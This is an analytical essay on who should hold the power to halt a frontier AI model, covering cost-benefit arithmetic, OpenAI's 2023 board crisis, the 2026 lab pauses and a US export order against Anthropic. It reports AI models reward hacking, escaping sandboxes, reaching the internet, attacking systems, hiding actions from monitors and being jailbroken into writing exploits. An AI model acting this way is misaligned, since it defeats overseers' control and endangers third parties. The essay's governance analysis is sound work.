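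If a model has a 2 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion loss, the expected loss is $20 billion. If halting the model avoids half of that, the expected harm avoided is $10 billion. If halting costs the holder of the power $3 billion and there are no other costs, the holder will halt only if it counts more than 30 percent of the avoided harm. A holder that counts 5 percent weighs $0.5 billion against $3 billion and leaves the model running. A holder that counts 80 percent weighs $8 billion against $3 billion and halts, unless it adds a strategic cost of more than $5 billion, as a government might if it fears that a foreign rival will take the lead.

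These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them for a real model. But the loss is not extreme by the industry's own standards. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misbehaving agents might take over the internet and cause "hundreds of billions of dollars in damage". He was describing a possibility that worried him and did not estimate how likely it was.

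The table changes one figure at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Change to the example | Harm weighed by a holder counting 5 percent | Harm weighed by a holder counting 80 percent | Who halts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.5 billion | $8 billion | Only the holder counting 80 percent |
| Chance of harm rises from 2 to 15 percent | $3.75 billion | $60 billion | Both |
| Halting avoids a tenth of the harm, not half | $0.1 billion | $1.6 billion | Neither |
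| Loss falls to $300 billion | $0.15 billion | $2.4 billion | Neither |
| Cost of halting rises to $9 billion | $0.5 billion | $8 billion | Neither |
| Cost of halting falls to $0.3 billion | $0.5 billion | $8 billion | Both |

How much of the loss a developer counts depends partly on the law. If courts could reliably make the developer pay for half the harm, it would count at least $5 billion in the example and would halt. But a court has to establish fault and cause, and a small company cannot pay for a loss many times its own value. Amodei wants to keep existing liability law and add regulation to it. Mowshowitz agrees, writing that liability is vital but "cannot do the job on its own".

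The share of harm that a halt avoids depends on whether a rival's model could be used to cause the same harm. If a developer stops a model that writes hidden notes in customers' files, the notes stop, whatever its competitors are selling. If it withdraws a model that can help build a biological weapon and another company sells an equally capable one, a determined customer will switch to that one. According to ABC News, Amodei says that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. So when rivals can reproduce a danger, a halt by one company delays it by months at most.

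The share is even negative if, as Anthropic argued when it dropped its pledge, a lone pause can leave the world less safe. In that case, even a holder that counts all of the harm and loses nothing by stopping the model should leave it running. This argument is convenient for a company that wants to continue, and outsiders can hardly check it because it depends on what rivals would do.

When a rule binds every developer, a halt prevents more harm and sets each developer back less, because none falls behind the others. This may be why Anthropic waits less time on its own than Amodei recommends for all developers. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that the company now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones, while Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. UNN attributes the difference to investors' demands and competition,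 both of which would make waiting alone more damaging to a company.

Outsiders know little about that cost. Scripps News quotes Amodei as writing of "costly delays" at Anthropic, without a figure. The company announced that its training delay would last until at least January, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Its shares, which had begun trading eleven days earlier, then rose 15.9 percent in a day. One day's price change isn't enough to separate the effect of the delay from that of other news about a volatile new stock, but there is no sign that investors punished the company. A reputation for care may appeal to some customers and recruits enough to offset part of the cost.

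Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Such a visible failure raises everyone's estimate of the danger and makes carrying on embarrassing, so the pause reveals little about what the holder of the power would do without an incident. Anthropic's delay is better evidence because, by the company's own account, no incident prompted it, but it is short and self-imposed. Amodei says that he will extend it if safety work has not gone well enough by January, and an extension would be stronger evidence.

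Whether a holder would stop a model depends on its own estimate of the chance of harm, and so on what it knows about the model. Suppose that nine models in ten are harmless and the tenth has a 20 percent chance of causing the loss. A holder that can't tell them apart puts the chance at 2 percent for each. At that estimate, a holder that counts 5 percent of the loss never stops a model. If it learned that it had the dangerous one, it would weigh an expected loss of $5 billion against the $3 billion cost of stopping, and would stop it. With the same 2 percent estimate, a holder that counts 80 percent of the loss stops all ten, nine of them needlessly. Better information would correct both decisions without changing the share of the loss that either holder counts.

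The condition is a simplification. It converts deaths into money, counts a loss of $1,000 billion as only a thousand times worse than a loss of $1 billion, and covers a single choice, although a holder can pause first and learn more. A short pause costs less than a shutdown, so a holder that would never shut a model down permanently might still suspend it for a week. Whether that pause prevents any harm depends on what the developer fixes during it.

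### Three ways to fail

In the example, if the $3 billion is the whole cost of stopping the model and stopping it avoids $10 billion in harm, the holder who counts 5 percent of the harm fails to stop a model that should be stopped. This is partly because other people bear most of the harm.

Suppose stopping the model would also cost customers $9 billion. The total cost is then $12 billion, more than the harm avoided, so the model should stay on. The holder that counts 80 percent of the harm still weighs $8 billion against its own $3 billion cost and stops the model, which is a false halt. A holder that cares a lot about danger and little about customers will make this mistake often. Requiring several holders to agree would prevent some false halts but cause more missed halts.

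For a pretextual halt, let $G$ be what the holder gains from a purpose other than safety, perhaps a lower price or a political concession. It then halts when

$$p \times d \times s \times L + G > C,$$

and if the model is harmless, it halts whenever $G$ exceeds $C$. This creates a difficulty for anyone designing a halt power. Making it cheap for the holder to stop a model makes a safety halt more credible, but it makes a threat over prices more credible too. Raising the holder's concern for the harm does not have this side effect, though it may add false halts.

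Some people already suspect that proposals to slow AI down are a pretext. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) argues that Amodei wants rules that work through institutions tied to Anthropic and its associates, and repeats a joke that retitles his essay "We Must Regulate My Competition". The article is a polemic and doesn't establish his motives, but if many people have this suspicion about whoever can stop a model, they will be reluctant to accept even a justified halt. Amodei's own plan, set out in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, tries to limit this risk. According to The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026), it would let a government block a model only for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that could speed up the other three, with safeguards against political favouritism. Such limits make it harder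 to block a model on a pretext, but they leave out dangers that nobody has named.

People therefore need to believe both that the holder will stop a dangerous model and that it will not use the power for other ends. If they doubt that it will stop a dangerous model, hospitals and banks come to rely on the model without keeping a substitute, and the developer has less reason to prepare safeguards. Stopping the model then becomes more expensive and politically harder. If the holder's cost rises from $3 billion to $9 billion, even the holder counting 80 percent no longer acts, as the doubters expected.

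Without the second belief, developers invest less, as they do when they expect to recover only 25 of the 30 they spend. Kydland and Prescott suspected in 1977 that companies were not investing in new sources of oil because they expected future price controls. They also argued that workers who controlled a government might rationally choose a constitution that stopped them from seizing capital, since people would then save more and wages would rise. Limits on a halt power can benefit its holder in the same way. Staff who expect the holder to use a fault as a pretext to gain leverage also have a reason not to report it, so a distrusted holder will fail to order some halts that are needed.

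Reputation may help. In Aghion and Tirole's account, a patient superior who deals with many subordinates can build a reputation for overruling them only on important matters, even though she would overrule a subordinate whenever it suited her if they dealt only once. A restaurant regulator makes enough decisions to build such a reputation. But there are few frontier developers and serious halts are rare, so whoever holds the power to stop a model may face the first big decision before anyone has a record to judge them by.

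### Four questions for any holder

To act in time, whoever holds the power to stop a model needs a source of information that does not depend on the people who want to continue, and enough skill to understand it within hours or days. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of why Amodei expects he would notice, or would then stop.

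Whether a power to stop a model is believable depends partly on whether its holder can carry out the halt. The order must reach every running copy, including those that other companies distribute. To retrain the model, the holder may depend on the staff of the company that opposed the retraining.

Whether the power is believable also depends on whether its holder would want to use it. That depends on how much of the harm the holder takes into account, what it would lose by stopping the model, and what else it could gain. The motives of the individuals who vote matter too, because a director with shares or an official facing an election may weigh these things differently from the body they sit on.

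A power to stop a model is less believable if the decision is unlikely to last. Shareholders can replace directors, courts can suspend an order, and a new government can withdraw one. The holder of the power may also reverse its own decision, because customers leave and lost sales grow with every week that the model is off. A developer that expects the order to lapse has little reason to start fixing the model.

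## The company's own board and managers

Some argue that a model's developer should hold the power to halt it because the developer knows the model best, can act fastest and controls the computers the model runs on. These claims are each partly true, but they describe a company's engineers better than its directors, who have the formal authority.

### Knowledge, speed and control

A developer can see a model misbehave before anyone outside knows that the model exists. In February 2026, Anthropic's staff noticed that Mythos Preview, a model in training, was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code even on tasks that had never mentioned one. They took this as a sign of reward hacking, or earning rewards in training without properly doing the task. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), they discarded three days of training, went back to an earlier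 copy that had not learned the habit, and changed the training tasks. An outside body could hardly have caught the problem within three days.

People with access to the evidence may still not understand it. After Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. When automated monitors flagged faulty training tasks, its reviewers had also sometimes dismissed the warnings as false alarms. Mowshowitz points out in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI's models in training had shared what amounted to a message board for months, and that the company noticed only after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

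Directors may not learn what engineers know. Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023, said in a 2024 interview that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Staff may also hesitate to pass on bad news. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, they had warned colleagues about possible new model designs that would be harder to understand or control. OpenAI says that it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information and that their safety concerns played no part. The researchers dispute this. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reports that they wrote to the company's safety oversight groups, saying the way OpenAI had talked about the dismissals might discourage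 open disagreement. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, but colleagues who believe the researchers have the same reason to keep quiet as the subordinate in Aghion and Tirole's model.

The argument from speed is stronger. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of picking up suspicious activity. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. So a run can stop within about an hour, which is faster than any board or regulator could act. The rule also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. But it covers only the first hour of a single run. Speed is a good reason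 to let engineers stop a model at once, but it is a much weaker reason to let the company decide whether to restart it.

Companies have real but incomplete control over the computers their models use. The break-ins that Anthropic reported on 30 July happened in an outside testing firm's environment, where somebody had left internet access open by mistake. Anthropic could change its own systems, but it had to ask its testing partners to adopt new practices. A model that escapes the environment meant to contain it is also, for a while, outside the control that this argument relies on.

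### Directors, the chief executive and safety committees

When people say that a company paused a model, they usually mean that its managers did. The chief executive can order a halt without the board's approval. The board can overrule or dismiss the chief executive, but it meets only occasionally. "Safety committee" can mean either staff who advise the chief executive or directors who oversee him.

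Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of staff makes recommendations about dangerous capabilities. The chief executive, or someone he chooses, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. A committee of directors can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. Anthropic gives the equivalent decision to its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, and requires board approval in only a few cases. Under both arrangements, a model goes ahead if the chief executive wants it to and the directors do nothing.

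The companies have published little about who made the decisions of 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the Hugging Face breach forced the company to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke to reporters when the company announced its new safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In its accounts of the August pauses, OpenAI wrote "we" throughout and mentioned no vote by the board or its committee. Anthropic did the same, although it credited its security team with directing a company-wide effort in April to strengthen its defences. The 2026 pauses are therefore evidence about managers, but they provide very little evidence about whether directors would stop a model that managers wanted to run.

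### OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's directors once acted against their chief executive. In 2023 a nonprofit controlled the company, and the nonprofit's six directors could hire and fire the chief executive without asking investors. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion and supplied the computers, had no seat on the board.

On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Altman and removed Greg Brockman as chairman. The four were Toner, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them and gave no details. Microsoft learned of the decision just before the public did. Brockman resigned the same day.

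Over the weekend, investors and senior staff pressed the board to take Altman back. The directors refused, and late on Sunday they appointed Emmett Shear, a founder of the video site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Within hours Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that he was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new research group. By the end of Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, had signed a letter threatening to follow the two men unless the board resigned. Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board, with D'Angelo the only director kept from the old one.

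No court had overturned the dismissal. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the episode for OpenAI, found that the directors had acted within their discretion, according to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024. The directors lost because much of the company's value lay in people who could leave, and another company was offering those people jobs and computers. Hart had warned that a mine's manager can hold up its new owner from inside, and at OpenAI nearly the whole workforce held up the board in this way.

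Many employees had a financial reason to oppose Altman's removal, because they held shares and expected to sell some of them in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. His departure put that deal at risk. The directors' silence also hurt their standing with the staff, some of whom might have sided with them if shown a specific danger.

The directors could have held out. According to The New York Times, Toner told executives that even the destruction of the company could be consistent with its mission. That position makes sense if closing OpenAI would have ended the work. But Microsoft already had broad rights to OpenAI's technology and would have hired its researchers, who would have carried on at a company with no nonprofit board above it. Under the condition for a halt, the share of the harm avoided would have been close to zero.

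The episode is an imperfect test of a halt power, because nobody was trying to stop a model. WilmerHale concluded that the dismissal came from a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. A halt also needs far less cooperation than a change of chief executive, since a few engineers can take a hosted model offline even if most of their colleagues object. But a board that orders a halt against the chief executive's wishes must be ready to dismiss him if he refuses, and he has little reason to fear dismissal if he knows the staff would follow him out. Directors would be in a much stronger position than OpenAI's were if their chief executive were unpopular or if no rival could hire all the staff at once.

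### The pauses of 2026

By 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had both stopped some of their own work. Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning (RL), the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for doing them well. OpenAI attributed its August measures to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that Astra, a model not yet released, might reach the "Critical" threshold for cyberattack in the Preparedness Framework. The framework required OpenAI to slow work on Astra until the safeguards were ready, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the work it then restarted.

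In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused frontier model training for 11 days. The Tribune reported the restart in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Late that month, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had also dropped a planned public release.

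| Company | What stopped | How long | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | RL training of its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, after the July incident | Hugging Face, and the early signs about Astra |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | The training environment needed higher safety and security standards |
| Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly its own | Running again by 31 August | Break-ins and other unauthorised acts by Claude models during tests |
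| Anthropic | Higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks, with some still off on 31 August | The same incidents |
| OpenAI | Training, and tool-using tests and internal runs, of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | A research model had reached the internet |
| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved in late September | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests |

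Anthropic's six-week training delay and its suspension of new releases followed in November.

These halts were real, and the companies say they were expensive. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the model use it covers. But most of the pauses followed incidents that the public already knew about or soon would.

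Anthropic intervened earlier in the year without a public incident to prompt it. In April it froze all changes to its production RL environments for about a month because it was making new environments faster than people could check them. It had also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's private reasoning, which may teach a model to hide its reasoning. During the freeze it flagged more than 10 percent of the environments and restored them only after repairs. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and delayed most new features. These decisions suggest that managers will accept some delay on the advice of their own staff. They are weaker evidence that managers would accept delay to protect outsiders, because a model that learns to cheat on its tasks is also a worse product.

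The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra is more informative. OpenAI gave up the launch because of a test, which reportedly found a fault that could harm other people. It sacrificed less than it might seem, since it could keep selling the earlier Astra, but a company that cared only about launching on time could easily have dismissed the test as too strict.

OpenAI's restarts are less reassuring. On 1 September it judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release, partly because of a test based on the Hugging Face incident. Its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to attack surrounding systems in 56 percent of the trials in that test, and Astra never did. OpenAI designed and graded the test itself. It had also spent August hardening its research environments, but a research model got out onto the internet only 23 days after the large run restarted.

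During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. Some succeeded, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI says it repaired the flaws and found no route that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. On 22 October METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, reported further weaknesses from an earlier review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI said it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the repairs. Training had resumed three weeks before the groups' findings became public.

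Outsiders also depend on the company to learn that a pause has happened. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some RL environments for several weeks. Nolan (2026) noted that this made it the second leading developer to reveal a training pause. The two statements may be compatible, because Anthropic stopped only its riskier environments, but nobody outside the company could have checked the claim when it was made.

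### Whether one company can slow down alone

Managers have an argument for pausing for only weeks, as they did in 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei writes that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it to make models behave as intended. He believes that developers could gain this time by coordinating, without losing commercial advantage or the American lead, but some of that coordination is legally difficult and would need government support. He wants developers to improve models more slowly, without stopping training altogether, so that they have time to make each model safe and outside evaluators have time to confirm it.

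Axios compared the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that two developers each get 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race, but if only one slows down, it gets 0 and its rival gets 4. Each developer does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 1. Neither can rely on the other's promise to match a slowdown, because a developer that saw its rival slow down would race to get 4 instead of 3.

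But suppose racing against a slower rival has a payoff of only 2, perhaps because the developer also fears its own model. Slowing down is then the best reply to a rival that slows down, and both can get 3 if each can be sure the other will slow down. The prisoner's dilemma requires both a way for developers to check on each other and somebody to punish whoever races, but this version requires only the checking. Anthropic has described itself as a developer in this second situation. The legal publication Lawfare quotes Anthropic's research institute as expecting to slow down or pause if others near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". Nobody can test whether Anthropic would do this until the other developers verifiably slow down or pause.

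Pachocki appears to think that companies can do a good deal before any agreement. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him as saying that no developer has solved the safety problems well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, and that he expects and hopes for voluntary slowdowns until the industry has shared safety standards. The record supports him on short pauses. If American developers are a few months apart, as Amodei says, a two-week pause would use up only a small part of a lead, while a year-long pause would use up all of it. Willison (2026) reproduces what Pachocki considers the best reason to keep going, which is that defenders will need powerful models against other people's dangerous ones. Pachocki added that this must not become an excuse for recklessness.

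Fortune (2026) reported that in July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the American government to help build the means to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. Critics replied that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that companies could stop themselves, an objection that the newsletter The AI Daily Brief said had merit. The objection has merit for faults in one company's own model, such as the hidden notes, but less for a danger that a rival's model would soon reproduce. Managers can blur this difference by citing competition as a reason to keep running their own faulty models.

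In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern is sincere but thinks it comes second to his commercial ambitions, since Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. Karpf expects Anthropic to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way. The company's change of policy in February fits that prediction, though its training delay in November counts somewhat against it.

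Companies could also agree to slow down for their own commercial benefit. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, and Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of breaking it may deter developers from cooperating on safety even when the public would clearly benefit. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* warns that heavy rules would crush new companies and protect established ones. Both describe the danger of several companies stopping at once on a pretext. The risk of losing customers to rivals deters a single developer from stopping without good reason, but not if its rivals have agreed to stop too.

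For now the companies are mostly on their own. Altman and Elon Musk, who runs the developer xAI, welcomed Amodei's essay, but Musk added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would leave the strongest models running inside the companies, where Anthropic thinks sabotage is most likely to begin. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and China's Global Times called it an attempt to hold China back.

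### Would the company use the power well?

A developer's managers have better information than any outsider, but a board has to get most of its information from those managers. Outside reviewers help only if the company doesn't block their findings. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of what METR could share from its pilot review. Directors could learn things that managers had not chosen to tell them by hiring their own technical staff, with access to the monitoring records and no part in the launch.

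The company can carry out a halt more completely than anyone else, because it hosts the model and employs the people who know how to retrain it. Anthropic's three-day rollback needed engineers who understood both the fault and the training run.

A developer's willingness to act depends heavily on how much it would lose. If it counts only a small share of the harm, it may accept a few weeks without some training but not the loss of its main product. The pauses fit this pattern, since all of them stopped training, testing or a future release, and none took away a model that customers were already using. False halts are therefore unlikely when the company holds this power, but missed halts become more likely as customers come to depend on a model.

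The developer could also abuse the power, for example by citing safety as a pretext for cutting off a customer that competes with it. Customers who expect this will build less on its models. But a developer that keeps the power need not fear hold-up by someone else, so it has a strong reason to keep investing in both safer and more dangerous models.

Managers who order a halt can reverse it whenever they choose, and no outsider had a say in any of the 2026 restarts. Directors have some legal room to keep a halt in place longer. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both Delaware public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Directors could cite that duty to defend keeping a profitable model switched off. But only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how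 directors strike this balance, so people harmed by a board's failure to order a halt could not use the same law against the board.

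## A government that can order a private developer to stop

People harmed because a company failed to stop a model have almost no recourse against its directors under company law, but they can turn to their government. A government can order a company to act against its managers' wishes, and it loses no sales when a model goes offline. However, regulators usually have only specific powers, and no law describes a case like the hidden notes in customers' files.

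Legislatures have long dealt with this problem by writing broad laws. American law lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the agency that licenses reactors, issue whatever orders it considers necessary to protect public health. That wording covers faults nobody had imagined when Congress passed the law in 1954. The agency decides what is necessary and a court usually reviews the decision only afterwards, so it holds something close to the residual control right on questions of safety.

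In the summer of 2026, no American statute gave an agency the power to order a developer to stop an AI model, but officials used an export control law to stop one.

### The order of 12 June 2026

On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations for defending computer systems. At 5:21 that Friday afternoon, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality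 in real time, so within hours it cut off all customers from both models. Its older models remained available.

The cause was a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

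The two sides disagree about what happened in the hours before the letter. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes a senior official who blamed the company's attitude. Officials also claimed that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to access Mythos's full cyber capabilities. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and Anthropic had refused. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

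Outsiders can't settle who said what on the telephone, but they can check the danger more easily. Anthropic gave the same task to its older models and to other companies' models. Many weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same exploit, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. If those results are right, the halt prevented almost no harm, because an attacker could have got the same help from a model still on sale. A security researcher who had read the findings took a similar view, according to the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. However, Anthropic had an incentive to play down the fault, and if officials were right about the full abilities of Mythos, the order is much easier to defend.

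On 26 June Commerce let Mythos 5 return for a limited set of American organisations, while Fable 5 stayed under the ban. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, but officials could find out who was using it, which they could not do for a product open to the public. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring general access the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, which an older model answers instead. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and judged both extremely strong. If that is accurate, the case for withdrawing Fable 5 within hours looks weak in hindsight.

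### An export law used as an off switch

Commerce sent what lawyers call an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that new rules normally need. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* notes that Commerce has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

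The legal case for the order depends on the concept of a deemed export. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States legally counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers this framework plausible on its face. A model's weights are plainly technology. Some of its answers may be too, because the rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include cyberattack tools.

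But customers never receive the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user only sends a prompt and gets a reply, and that Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce could answer that foreign firms can copy a model's abilities by training their own on its replies to huge numbers of questions, which Anthropic itself has complained about. But the rules do not treat handing over compiled software as a deemed export, even though an engineer can, with effort, reconstruct the original code from it. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

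The two legal authorities that Commerce cited fit the order unevenly. One concerns military-intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, whereas the ban applied to foreigners of every nationality. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security, and is loose enough to work almost as a residual right if using a model counts as exporting it. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but Commerce withdrew the order a week later, so the courts may never rule on whether these authorities supported the order.

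The order also contradicted the president's stated policy. Mollenkamp reported in CQ-Roll Call that an executive order in early June had set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. According to the R Street Institute, it also expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. Within two weeks, one company needed a licence to let foreigners use its product.

Because the law concerned exports, Commerce could decide who received the model but had no obvious way to order a repair or switch off one capability. Rozenshtein warns that barring foreign employees from a model could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix it. The ban also did not stop an American from passing the model's answers to someone abroad.

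### Bargaining while the model was off

Anthropic repaired a filter and, when the controls ended, promised to give government testers earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, with its own staff to help. It also promised to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary security standard for the industry. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments.

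This can be read as hold-up. Suppose a withdrawn model would have earned its developer 10 a week and a court needs 12 weeks to rule on the order. Even a developer certain of winning loses 120 by waiting. Grossman and Hart's bargaining rule splits the savings from settling evenly. If the government loses nothing while the model is off, settling saves 120, and the developer accepts terms that cost it 60. If the government also loses 40, settling saves 160, so the developer saves 80 of its 120 and concedes only 40. In either case, the terms need not relate to the fault.

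Both sides had reasons to settle in June. Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public only weeks earlier, and Rozenshtein thought a long ban might have shaken confidence in the American AI industry. Critics who suspect the order's stated reason was a pretext point out that Commerce placed no such controls on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Anthropic says could do the same things, and that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated the order as vindication in his own quarrel with the company.

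But the evidence that the halt was purely a pretext is weak. The report came from one of Anthropic's own investors, Commerce dropped the controls once there was a repair, and the promises concern testing and security, not prices or politics. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, report that officials had told Anthropic the restrictions would end once they had dealt with the security concerns. Most likely, a real worry led officials to order a halt far wider than the fault required, and they then used it to get things they already wanted. Some of those things, especially early access, would help a regulator do its job. Hold-up theory still applies when the terms are good, as long as a developer expects to make concessions after it has spent its money.

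The order also gave later government requests more force. In late June the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, its next model, to a small number of partners approved by the government. Although no statute required it to, OpenAI agreed to start with a preview for those partners and widen access over the following weeks. Gold, in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, quotes OpenAI as saying that such a process should not become "the long-term default". Two weeks earlier, a request to Anthropic had preceded an order that cut off everyone's access to its best models. OpenAI may have shared the government's concern about GPT-5.6, but the Anthropic order also gave it a reason not to refuse.

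A halt made at a government's request is quick, and it can be narrower than one ordered under a statute that fits the case badly. But it may leave no written reasons and nothing for a court to review. Customers and rivals can't tell which faults would prompt the next request, so they can't prepare for it.

Fried's *Who Governs the Machine?* quotes a French government advisory council on AI that called the June suspension "the materialization of the kill switch". European hospitals and firms lost the model although they had no part in the dispute. They may now spend more to avoid depending on one supplier, which is a cost of the American power even if officials never use it again.

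### The Pentagon and Claude's limits

The Pentagon spent the spring penalising Anthropic for keeping limits that defence officials thought too strict, but in June another part of the American government thought the company's safeguards too weak. The Pentagon dispute is the nearest known case of a state trying to change what a frontier model will do without stopping it.

In July 2025 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to put its models on classified American networks. According to Fried, the Pentagon accepted contract terms that restricted the use of Claude for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to include "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which takes its dates from the appeal court's opinion, reports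 that Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until the 27th to accept the new language, and that Anthropic refused on the 26th.

In Grossman and Hart's terms, "any lawful use" would have given the department the residual control right over its own use of Claude. Anthropic was willing to give up nearly all of that right but wanted to keep two prohibitions.

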